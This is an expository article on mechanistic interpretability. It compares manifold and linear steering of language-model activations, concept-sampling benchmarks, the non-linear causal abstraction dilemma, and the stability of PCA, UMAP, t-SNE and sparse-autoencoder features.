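A network can contain a curve that its later layers don't use. Suppose a layer places the months on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ, but the later layers use only cos θ, which separates winter from summer. PCA would still find the whole circle, and a classifier trained on both coordinates could tell April from October. But the network's output would be the same for both months, because both have a cosine of zero.

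An intervention can expose this by replacing the activation at one layer while the network runs on a prompt, then letting the remaining layers compute the output. In this example, changing sin θ doesn't affect the output, even if the circle shows up clearly in the data. The interventions in the line-breaking and days-of-the-week studies did change the output, but nearly all of them jumped from one value's position to another's without testing the points in between.

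### Straight lines and curved paths

To test a curve, one can move the activation along it in small steps and watch the output. The usual alternative is linear steering, which moves in a straight line from h₀ to h₁:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between January and July is the centre, which is equally far from every month and represents none of them. The path along the circle passes through April at its midpoint, or through October if it goes the other way.

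The effect on the output depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose that each month's score is ten times the dot product of the activation with that month's direction, and that the network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. At April's position on the circle, April has a probability of 0.65, and March and May have 0.17 each. On the straight line from January to July, January is the most likely month until the centre, where all twelve months have a probability of 1/12, and July is the most likely after that. April never has more than 1/12. Over short distances, the two paths have nearly the same effect. Halfway along the straight line from January to March, February has a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.65 on the circle.

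Each score in this example is a linear function of the activation, so nothing here computes with angles. An orderly response along a curve therefore doesn't show that later layers follow the curve or use its coordinate.

### Matching activations to outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What is four months after January?" about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They fitted a curve to the activations in three steps:

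1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
2. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gives one centroid for each value of the concept.
3. Fit a cubic spline through the centroids in their known order. A cubic spline is a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials joined end to end.

The spline s turns a coordinate u into an activation. Manifold steering moves evenly in this coordinate:

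h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

They then built a matching curve from the outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the concept's values, with one extra entry for all other tokens. Taking the square root of each probability gives a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the squares add up to one. In this Hellinger space, the distance between two distributions p and q is

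d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.63 apart. They fitted a second spline through these points. For weekdays and months it forms a closed loop, since the model gives most of the probability to one answer and much of the rest to its neighbours.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the two curves. They then steered between every pair of values, with 50 points on each path, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they calculated the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(p_i q_i), from each output to the nearest point on the output curve, then summed these distances along the path to get a total they call "energy".

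They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that produce those outputs. An R² score measures how closely these activations follow the original spline. In the table, "curve" means the activation spline, except in the R² column, where it means the path found by this search.

| Task | Correlation with output distances: curve | Straight line | Energy: curve | Straight line | R²: search | Straight line |
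|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The high correlations in the first column indicate what the paper calls an approximate isometry, meaning that distances along one curve are nearly proportional to distances along the other. Manifold steering moved the probability through neighbouring values in turn, for instance from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Linear steering made the probability jump between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the path, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any value of the concept. On average, the energy of linear steering was 2.8 times that of manifold steering.

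They describe each method as finding the shortest path under a different measure of length. Linear steering uses ordinary length. For manifold steering, the squared length of a small step Δh is

‖Δh‖² / (α·e^(−E(h)) + β)

where e^(−E(h)) is proportional to how common activations near h are, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through regions without natural activations therefore count as longer. The arc from January to July is 1.57 times as long as the straight line, so it becomes the shorter path once a step off the circle counts for more than 1.57 times as much as a step on it. The backwards search measures a step by how much it changes the output.

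### How much the known order explains

The near-isometry is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest, because both splines go through the centroids in an order the researchers supplied. Suppose the 26 letters had no order and were all equally far from one another, in both the activations and the outputs. If straight lines joined them alphabetically, all the links within each path would have the same length, so distances along the two paths would still have a correlation of exactly 1.

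The steering results have a similar problem. The spline from A to D goes through the centroids for B and C, so the output should change to B and then C even if the letters have no geometric order. A straight line from A to D would miss both centroids.

The correlations for straight-line distances are better evidence of an order, because unordered points at equal distances would give no correlation. By this measure the order is clear for weekdays (0.89) and weaker for ages (0.36). The probability that the model gives to neighbouring answers is also evidence of an order. A sharper test would leave out Wednesday when fitting the spline and check whether the point halfway between Tuesday and Thursday produces Wednesday. Unordered points would probably produce a mixture of Tuesday and Thursday.

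The backwards search depends less on the activation spline. For weekdays, the output has eight probabilities that add up to one, so only seven can vary freely, while the search could change 32 coordinates. Many different activations could therefore have produced the same outputs. However, the R² score ignores any differences between the paths in directions along which the spline doesn't extend.

These experiments also concern the model's answer, not the steps that lead to it. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by correct answer, close to the end of the network, where one would expect activations to be arranged much like the output probabilities. They acknowledge that they changed only quantities that appear directly in the output, and they leave intermediate quantities for future work.

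### Grids and a video model

They extended the method to two dimensions with prompts that teach the model an arrangement. They assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a 5 by 5 grid and listed the words along a random walk between neighbouring cells. With a long enough list, the model's activations take on the layout of the grid. Distances along a smooth surface through the centroids correlated with output distances at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 by 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder, the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. Steering along one coordinate of the 5 by 5 surface moved the predicted position along one axis of the grid and had little effect on the other. This is evidence that the two coordinates can be controlled separately, although the researchers again supplied the layout.

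They also trained a small network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. The network's encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and these activations lie near a curve that follows the car's position. They steered from one position to another through 20 points, either along the curve or in a straight line, and decoded the results into images. The car moved smoothly up the hill when they followed the curve, but on the straight line it became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end.

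The reported correlations for this network, 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines, add little evidence beyond the images because both sides of the comparison come from the same activations. The researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for position from the distances between an activation and the centroids.

### Sampling from a concept

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested representations by drawing random points from them. If a supposed representation of animals is exclusive, steering towards any point in it should make the model write about animals. If it is complete, the points together should produce many kinds of animal.

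MAxBench covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years), four models and ten methods. Two methods find a single direction. Five find an affine subspace, which is flat like an ordinary subspace but needn't pass through zero:

h = Lq + b

where the columns of L are directions, q lists the coordinates and b is an offset. The other three are SAEs, mixtures of factor analysers and the spline method of Wurgaft and colleagues.

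The researchers collected activations from sentences such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", just before the final word, and withheld some values or categories from each fit. They then gave the model general instructions unrelated to the concept. For each sampled point s, they replaced the activation h with

(1 − α)h + αs

and reduced α as the model wrote. Five instructions with 30 points each gave 150 outputs.

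A language model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, being fluent and following the instruction. The concept score measures exclusivity. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures completeness using the entropy of the values and categories that the outputs mention. For days of the week, outputs spread evenly over all seven days score 2, and outputs split evenly between Monday and Tuesday score 2·log 2/log 7, or 0.71. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.2 give 0.62.

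Each cell in the table below gives exclusivity, completeness and the overall score, averaged over the concepts. The affine column shows results for the method that takes its directions from the differences in average activations between every pair of values.

| Model | Prompting | Affine subspace | SAE | Single direction (difference in means) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.67 / 0.90 / 0.98 | 1.64 / 1.53 / 1.59 | 0.63 / 1.18 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 1.42 / 1.04 |
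| Gemma-3-27B | 1.99 / 1.54 / 1.75 | 1.34 / 1.41 / 1.45 | 0.96 / 1.42 / 1.25 | 0.75 / 1.34 / 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.98 / 1.52 / 1.71 | 0.94 / 1.46 / 1.22 | 0.73 / 1.39 / 1.12 | 0.67 / 1.39 / 1.10 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.95 / 1.51 / 1.61 | 0.99 / 1.52 / 1.26 | 0.55 / 1.34 / 0.89 | 0.40 / 1.36 / 0.74 |

Telling the model to write about the concept worked best on the three larger models. Among the steering methods, affine subspaces beat SAEs on all four models, mainly because their outputs expressed the concept more often. The comparison slightly favours methods with an adjustable number of dimensions, because the researchers reported the score for whichever number worked best for each concept.

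### Why the offset matters

Most of this advantage comes from b, which the researchers set to the average activation for the concept. That average contains everything the seven days have in common, while the directions in L mostly describe how the days differ. Without b, a sampled point could contain the difference between Monday and Thursday but little to indicate that the topic is days. When the researchers set b to zero and kept the same directions, the scores fell on every model.

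They also tried the reverse, keeping the average but sampling around it in every direction instead of using L. On Gemma-3-1B this scored 1.39 overall, not far below the affine methods' 1.54 to 1.59 and well above the SAE. On the other three models it scored only 0.63, 0.32 and 0.31, so the directions also matter a great deal there. The SAE and single-direction methods had no offset, and it's unclear how much of their deficit would remain if they had one.

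### Splines on the days of the week

Appapogu and colleagues scored splines only on days, because a spline needs its points in order. Animals have no natural order, and twelve of them could be joined into about 240 million different open curves. Years do have an order, but the standard method needs the complete sequence. The table gives overall scores for the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
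|---|---|---|---|
| Spline, all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Affine subspaces (range of five methods) | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| SAE | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Among these three models, only the results for Gemma-3-27B support Appapogu and colleagues' claim that the spline with all seven days did best on this concept. On Llama, every affine method beat it. The row with missing days is the fairer comparison because the affine methods also worked from incomplete data, and in that row the spline was never clearly ahead.

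This doesn't contradict the steering results, because MAxBench rewards outputs that mention days and cover all of them, in any order. Random points around the average can do this well. A curve is best suited to producing a particular day, such as Wednesday rather than Thursday, by choosing a coordinate, but the benchmark gives no extra credit for that.

The row with missing days comes close to the test of leaving out Wednesday, but the scores can't show whether the spline filled the gap. If an otherwise perfect method never produced one of the seven days and covered the other six evenly, its diversity would be 2·log 6/log 7, or 1.84, and its overall score would fall from 2 to 1.96. With two missing days it would fall to 1.90. The observed drops of 0.02 to 0.09 are therefore compatible with a spline that never produced the missing days. One could check by looking at the individual outputs.

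The benchmark is also limited by its five test instructions, its use of one layer per model, and its automated judges, which can disagree with people. On Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts scored below a control set of unrelated nouns, so the methods may be missing much of the structure of those concepts.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why a successful intervention through a flexible learned map can be meaningless. A researcher who suspects a curved representation might prefer such a map because it finds the relevant quantity wherever it is in the network.

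Causal abstraction is the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Replacing its value with the value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

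To find such a variable in a network, one learns an invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates and reserves some coordinates for the variable. One then runs the network on two inputs, replaces the first input's reserved coordinates with the second's, and applies φ⁻¹ to get an activation back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search requires φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't.

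Sutter and colleagues prove that, without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
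5. The network solves the task.

Because every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and writes the algorithm's variable into the reserved coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation that gives the predicted answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

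They then checked whether training can find such maps. In one experiment, a small three-layer network received two pairs of vectors and had to tell apart two cases: the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, or they were equal in only one pair. With linear maps, the match to two plausible algorithms became much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the variables were no longer there. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network, the most complex map gave a match above 80%. The match to a third algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50% with every map. The researchers think their non-linear map was too small in this case.

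The experiments on sentences about names used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models tested learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. These maps reached 100% accuracy even on randomly initialised models. An untrained model has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so the method must have come from the map. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's own performance.

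Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the problem but can miss curved representations, while lifting the restriction makes a successful test uninformative. One response is to limit the map's complexity and report how accuracy changes with it. The results intuitively favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that preference.

Another response is to test the map on cases that differ from its training data. Maps that had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names had low accuracy when the names had never appeared in training, so holding out random examples isn't enough. The corresponding test for months of the year would be to fit the map without any prompt whose answer is April, then try to produce April.

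Wurgaft and colleagues propose a restriction that allows curves. They use coordinates on manifolds fitted to natural activations, without optimizing the fit to produce a particular output. This should prevent the failure in the untrained models. The centroid for Wednesday in an untrained network is just an average of its activations, and inserting it wouldn't make the network answer "Wednesday" except by luck. But the researcher can still influence the order of the values.

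### What a successful intervention shows

Suppose that moving an activation along a curve changes the network's answer from January to February and then to March. Later layers are then responding to something in that change, and making the change at that layer is enough to produce those answers for that kind of prompt. But the network may normally produce them in another way.

One reason is that the new activation may be unlike any that the network produces itself. Suppose the network's own activations h lie on a circle of radius 1, and a later neuron computes ReLU(u·h − 1.2), where u is a unit vector. Then u·h is never above 1, so the neuron is always off. Moving the activation to 2u gives the neuron a value of 0.8, and the output could change through a part of the network that real text never activates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*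 (2025) finds that several common interventions produce unnatural activations, and that these can activate such hidden pathways. Unnatural activations can also be harmless, for example if they differ from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later layers.

That work penalises departures from natural activations along the directions that matter. This reduces the problem, but only in simple settings, and it doesn't provide a general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Distance alone can't distinguish them, because a large step in a direction the network ignores does no harm. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on detecting harmful cases, adds that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

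Staying on a fitted manifold reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A centroid is an average, so perhaps no prompt produces it, and the spline between two centroids may cross a region with no natural activations. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's activations for the days mostly form seven separate clusters, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could be unusual even though it lies on the circle. One can check by comparing the distance from the steered activations to their nearest natural neighbours with the usual distance between natural activations.

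A different intervention is needed to show that the network needs the curve. It removes the position along the curve and leaves everything else in place. If performance on the task falls and other abilities don't, the network probably relies on that information. If performance stays the same, the network may still have a second copy of the information in another layer or at another token. To learn how the later layers use the position, researchers have to examine those layers' weights, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they found attention heads that rotate the curve of character counts.

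## Whether the extracted features stay the same across runs, samples and networks

An intervention tests a curve that someone has already extracted. If a second extraction gives a different curve, it isn't clear which one describes the network. An extracted feature may have to survive four changes:

1. A new random seed, with the same data and settings.
2. New settings, such as the number of neighbours, the perplexity or the number of latents.
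3. A new sample of activations, from other texts or from the same texts in different words.
4. A different network, which may be the same design trained again or another design altogether.

If a feature changes with the seed, the activations didn't determine it, so it is poor evidence about the network. A feature can still correctly describe one network even if it is missing from another. Explaining one network therefore requires the first three kinds of stability, and only claims about language models in general need the fourth, stability across networks.

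### Harmless differences and the choice of distance

Two maps of the months can look different but contain the same information. t-SNE may put January at the top in one run and at the bottom in the next, or reverse the months from clockwise to anticlockwise. Rotations, reflections and shifts leave the distances between points unchanged. The order of the latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is arbitrary too, so latent 512 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,031 in another. Researchers have to undo these differences before they can compare results fairly.

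A coordinate along a curve can vary in more ways. Suppose one method numbers the days of the year from 0 to 1 in proportion to the date, and another gives the squares of those numbers. Both put the days in the right order, and either set of numbers can be converted into the other. But the first puts the middle of the year at 0.5 and the second at 0.25. Neither is wrong unless someone has chosen how to measure distance, such as by length along the curve. Once they have, the coordinate can still differ only in its unit, starting point and direction.

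Length is a natural choice because it doesn't depend on how the points on a curve are numbered. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for smooth curves in general. For example, the quarter circle (cos(πt/2), sin(πt/2)), with t running from 0 to 1, has a constant speed of π/2, so its length is π/2. If t = τ² instead, the speed is πτ, and its integral from 0 to 1 is again π/2.

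Length depends on the scale of each direction in activation space, which is partly arbitrary because later weights can undo any rescaling. For example, doubling every activation's coordinate along u would turn the circle of months into an ellipse, (2 cos θ, sin θ). The straight-line distance would then be 0.57 between January and February and 1.01 between March and April. A claim that a network spaces the months evenly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how distance is measured. Measuring distance by the change in the network's output avoids the problem, because the output stays the same when the weights compensate for the rescaling.

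### Three measures of agreement

Neighbour overlap measures what share of a point's nearest neighbours in one map are also its nearest neighbours in another. Suppose a text about March has 9 of the same texts among its 15 nearest neighbours in both maps. The overlap for that text is 9/15, or 0.6, and the score for the whole map is the average over all points. If the maps placed 10,000 points at random, the expected overlap would be 15/9,999, or 0.0015, so 0.6 is far above chance even though six neighbours have changed. Some researchers instead divide by the number of distinct points in the two lists, which here is 15 + 15 − 9 = 21 and gives 0.43.

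The rank correlation of distances compares the whole layout of two maps. It is the correlation between the ranks of the distances between pairs of points in one map and the ranks for the same pairs in the other. For three points with distances of 1, 2 and 4 in the first map and 1, 5 and 3 in the second, the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, and the correlation is 0.5. Doubling the size of either map doesn't change the correlation. The measure mostly reflects long distances, because most pairs of points are in different clusters (97.5% of pairs if there are 40 clusters of equal size).

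The third measure is displacement after alignment. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, centre both maps, rotate or reflect the second to fit the first as closely as possible, and compute

D = min ‖Y − Y′R‖ / ‖Y‖

where the rows of Y and Y′ are the centred positions, R can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is zero for two maps that differ only by a rotation. It is about 1.4 for two unrelated maps of the same size with many points. A map that merely expands by 10% has a displacement of 0.1, because this version doesn't correct for size.

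All three measures compare maps only with one another, so a program that ignored the activations and always drew the same circle would get a perfect score on each. Trustworthiness and similar scores measure accuracy rather than stability.

### Principal components with similar variances

Exact PCA has no random steps, so the same activations always give the same components, apart from their signs, unless some variances are exactly equal. On a new sample of activations, however, components with nearly equal variances can change a great deal.

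For two coordinates with variances a and b and covariance c, the first component makes an angle φ with the first axis, where

tan 2φ = 2c / (a − b)

Suppose two variables have a true covariance of zero, but sampling error makes it 0.05 in a new sample. The first principal component turns by about 3 degrees if the variances are 2 and 1, but by about 32 degrees if they are 1.05 and 1.

The plane of the two components is the same in both cases, and only the axes within it have turned. For the flat circle of months, where the variances are equal, one should therefore compare the planes from two samples rather than their first components. Principal angles provide this comparison, since they are all zero when two subspaces coincide. The plane is stable if the last component kept has clearly more variance than the first component dropped. The curve of months that winds through four dimensions has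 four equal variances, so a plot of its first two components could look entirely different in a second sample, while the four-dimensional subspace would hardly change.

### Repeated runs of UMAP

UMAP is random mainly because computing the repulsion between all pairs of points would be slow. The standard program instead picks a few points at random and immediately moves the current point away from them, so each step depends on the order of the earlier ones.

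An average over a whole map can hide a few points that move a long way. GhostUMAP (Myeongwon Jung, Takanori Fujiwara and Jaemin Jo, 2024) measures the instability of individual points across repeated runs. Its successor, GhostUMAP2, gives each point slightly displaced copies at the start and checks whether they end up close together. If the copies scatter, the point's position in the map depends largely on chance. The isolated dots in Ning and colleagues' maps of LLaMA would be good candidates for this test.

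Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, instead change the UMAP algorithm so that it computes all the forces from one snapshot of the map and then moves all the points together. They compared it with the standard program on 66 datasets of tables, images, word vectors and measurements of single cells. Without a fixed random seed, points kept more of the same neighbours from run to run with ibUMAP on 58 of the datasets. ibUMAP was slightly less faithful to the data by most measures. In a controlled comparison on 59 datasets, the share of original neighbours it kept was 0.02 lower on average.

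Chen and colleagues also tested the map as input to further computation. They took 62 measurements of each of 56,962 cells, ran standard UMAP five times, and applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and treats the rest as noise. For the median pair of runs, the rank correlation of distances was 0.94, which suggests the maps were nearly the same. Yet 20.8% of the cells changed cluster, even after the researchers matched the clusters as well as they could. The number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45.

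ibUMAP raised the correlation to 0.999, but 22.0% of the cells still changed cluster. The likely reason is that HDBSCAN's result depends on small differences in density, which can split or merge a cluster while hardly affecting the long distances that dominate the correlation. Someone who clusters activations on a map should therefore measure the stability of the clusters directly.

With a fixed seed, both programs gave identical maps and clusters on every run. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce a figure, but it repeats only one of the possible results. It doesn't make the cluster assignments any more certain for cells that would change cluster under another seed.

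### Changing one setting

A setting can change a map by affecting how well the algorithm solves a problem or by changing the problem itself. Wang and colleagues studied the second case in SG-t-SNE-Π, a version of t-SNE that starts from an existing neighbour graph. Each point's links have probabilities p that add up to one. The user chooses a number λ, and for each point the algorithm finds the exponent γ for which the values p^γ add up to λ. It then divides these values by λ so that they add up to one again.

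For a point with three neighbours, this gives the following probabilities:

| λ | γ | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Third neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10.3 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

At λ = 10.3, the neighbour with the weakest link now has the strongest attraction. For a point with 20 neighbours, the same λ only makes the probabilities more equal. The same λ can therefore reverse the order of the neighbours in one part of the graph and preserve it in another.

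The researchers varied only λ, trying 16 values from 0.1 to 150 on six graphs with the same seed and starting positions. The average displacement between settings was 0.85 for Cora, a network of citations between 2,708 papers, and 0.10 for a graph of 70,000 handwritten digits. A graph of blood cells changed mostly between λ = 1 and λ = 5 and then settled.

With random starting positions, different seeds produced displacements of roughly 0.17 to 0.27. The choice of λ therefore mattered much more than the seed on Cora, but less than the seed on the digits. It was hard to predict which graphs would be sensitive. PubMed, another citation network, had the most uneven number of links per point, but its map moved by only 0.19.

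A researcher could apply the same procedure to the number of neighbours k in Isomap, which determined whether the winding curve of twelve months came out as a ring. This would mean fixing the activations, varying only k and reporting the range of k over which the months stay in the same order.

### Learned projections under noise

A learned projection is a network trained to reproduce the positions that t-SNE or UMAP gave to a dataset. It can place a new point without rerunning the algorithm. *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections* (Dennig and Keim, 2026) tested how such projections respond to small changes in the input, using two collections of 70,000 small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

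For each class, the researchers chose a typical image, called an anchor, and made 2,000 copies of it, adding random noise to every pixel but keeping the digit recognisable to people. They then measured how far from the anchor the projection placed the copies, and how often a copy landed closer to another class's anchor. The table shows averages over ten seeds for digits and UMAP. "Smoothed" means that training also penalised large derivatives of the projected position with respect to the pixels.

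| Network | Trustworthiness | Average displacement | Closer to another anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.859 | 1.80 | 29.4% |
| Small, smoothed | 0.858 | 0.27 | 0.6% |
| Large | 0.867 | 0.56 | 6.9% |
| Large, smoothed | 0.865 | 0.21 | 0.3% |

The displacement varies by a factor of almost nine, while trustworthiness varies by less than 0.01. The results for t-SNE were similar, with displacements from 4.6 to 24.8 and trustworthiness from 0.850 to 0.872. Trustworthiness doesn't measure where the projection puts noisy images because the researchers calculated it from clean test images.

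The noise also shifted the copies in a consistent direction, in addition to scattering them. In the small network, the average position of an anchor's noisy copies was 1.76 units from the anchor, almost as far as the average displacement of a single copy, so averaging many copies wouldn't have recovered the anchor's position.

This experiment measures sensitivity to noise within each trained projection, not agreement between projections. Adding noise to every pixel also produces images unlike any in the training data, so ordinary new images may disturb the projections less. For a projection of activations, rewording the text would be a more realistic test than adding noise. One could replace "The meeting is in March" with "We are meeting in March" and check that the coordinate stays near March.

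Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Dennig and Keim did not test activations from a language model's layers. The closest data they tested were the word vectors in the ibUMAP collection. Ning and colleagues did rerun UMAP on language model activations, but the reruns produced no comparable scores. The numbers above therefore show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it happens with activations.

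### Attributing coordinates to inputs

A learned projection can also help explain a map. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, use one to estimate which input dimensions determine a point's position. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the coordinates z that t-SNE or another method has assigned to the inputs x.
2. Train a network f to minimise the average of ‖f(x) − z‖².
3. Apply a standard attribution method for neural networks to each coordinate of f.

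They mainly use integrated gradients, which compares an input x with a baseline x₀, such as a blank image. The contribution of input dimension j is

(x_j − x₀_j) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_j dt

where t goes from 0 to 1 and the derivative is taken at x₀ + t(x − x₀), on the straight line between the two inputs. For example, let f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3). On the line, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 3t, which integrates to 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a contribution of 3. The contribution of x₂ is also 3. Together they account for the whole change in f, from 0 to 6.

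Jung and colleagues compared these attributions for 64-pixel images of digits with those from a classifier trained to recognise the digits. The average correlation was 0.38, while it was about zero for two earlier methods of explaining maps. In a t-SNE map of immune cells, the genes that contributed most for B cells included known B-cell markers.

The study's evidence for stability is limited. Agreement with the classifier was similar for new images and those used to make the map, so the attributions seem to hold for a new sample. But the study doesn't report what happens when t-SNE or the network f runs again with another seed.

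The attributions are probably somewhat unstable. If two input dimensions are always equal, f can reproduce the map perfectly using either or both, but the attributions will differ depending on which it uses. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a network can match the coordinates without using the inputs in the same way as the original method. This is likely to matter for activations, which have many correlated dimensions.

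The other reason is that rotating a map can change the scores. The researchers score each input dimension by adding the absolute values of its contributions to the two coordinates. Suppose pixel A contributes 1 and 0, and pixel B contributes 0.6 and 0.6. Their scores are 1 and 1.2. Rotating the map by 45 degrees changes A's contributions to 0.71 and 0.71, and B's to 0.85 and 0 (ignoring signs). The scores become 1.41 and 0.85, which reverses the ranking even though only the map's orientation has changed. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared contributions would avoid this, since it gives 1 for A and 0.85 for B at any angle.

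Because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, the method is better suited to neurons or SAE latents.

### New texts

Even if the method has no random steps, a curve can change when the texts change. Averages need enough texts to be reliable. In the earlier example, unrelated differences added about 100 to the squared distance between two texts, while neighbouring months on the winding curve differed by about 1.1. If the unrelated differences are independent, averaging 100 texts per month reduces their contribution to about 1, almost as large as the difference between the months, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 0.1.

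Changing the context can also shift the activations for the months themselves. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context shifts the activations of about 1,000 words in 23 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They put each word into a neutral prompt and into five others that directed attention to something specific, such as a typical situation or the feelings the word evokes. A word's shift is its activation in one of the five prompts minus its activation in the neutral one.

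If all words shifted by the same vector, a curve would keep its shape. The typical angle between a word's shift and the average direction was 38 to 50 degrees (the square root of the measure of spread), compared with 90 degrees for random directions. So a substantial part of the shift is common to all words and only moves a curve, but a substantial part also varies from word to word and can bend it.

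The shifts of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those of abstract words, and words with many close relatives in meaning shifted less. Both correlations were moderate, at most about 0.4 in size. The study supports the earlier concern about curves found with a single template, but it isn't about months in particular, so it doesn't show how much a ring of months would bend. A simple check is to fit the curve on one template, project activations from another onto it, and see whether the months are still in order.

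### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

SAEs start training from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs by pairing each latent in one with a latent in the other that had a similar direction, using each latent only once. They found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only about 30% of their latents. Top-k SAEs depended more on the seed than standard ones.

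Later that year, Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported better agreement after choosing their SAE design for consistency. Paired latents in their top-k SAEs for language models had an average similarity of 0.80. The two figures measure different things. An average of 0.80 could mean that four fifths of the latents are identical and the rest unrelated, or that all the pairs are only fairly similar.

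Bhalla and colleagues propose that manifolds explain much of the disagreement. If a concept lies on a curve or in a subspace of several dimensions, an SAE can divide it among latents in many equally good ways, and different seeds may lead to different divisions. Two SAEs would then represent the same shape even though their individual latents don't match.

Matching latents by cosine similarity works well for some shapes and badly for others. Suppose two SAEs each cover a flat circle with twelve evenly spaced latents, but one set is rotated by half a step. Each latent is then 15 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.97, and almost any test would count them as the same. On the winding four-dimensional curve, a shift of half a step lowers the similarity to 0.84 with twelve latents and to 0.43 with six. Dense tiling therefore makes SAEs agree, and they look different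 only when they tile a strongly bent curve coarsely.

Choosing different axes for the same subspace can have a larger effect. Suppose one SAE describes a four-dimensional subspace with latents along its four axes and their opposites. Another could use the directions

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

and their opposites. These four are also perpendicular to one another, but no direction in either SAE has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. A test of single latents would find no match at all, although the two subspaces are identical.

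Bhalla and colleagues' main experiments vary the SAE's design, size and number of active latents but don't compare seeds, so the proposal remains a hypothesis. One piece of evidence against it is that crosscoders of different sizes in the line-breaking study divided the curve of character counts in much the same way, which suggests that the division isn't always arbitrary. A competing explanation is that an SAE doesn't have room for every rare feature, and different seeds may lead it to learn different ones.

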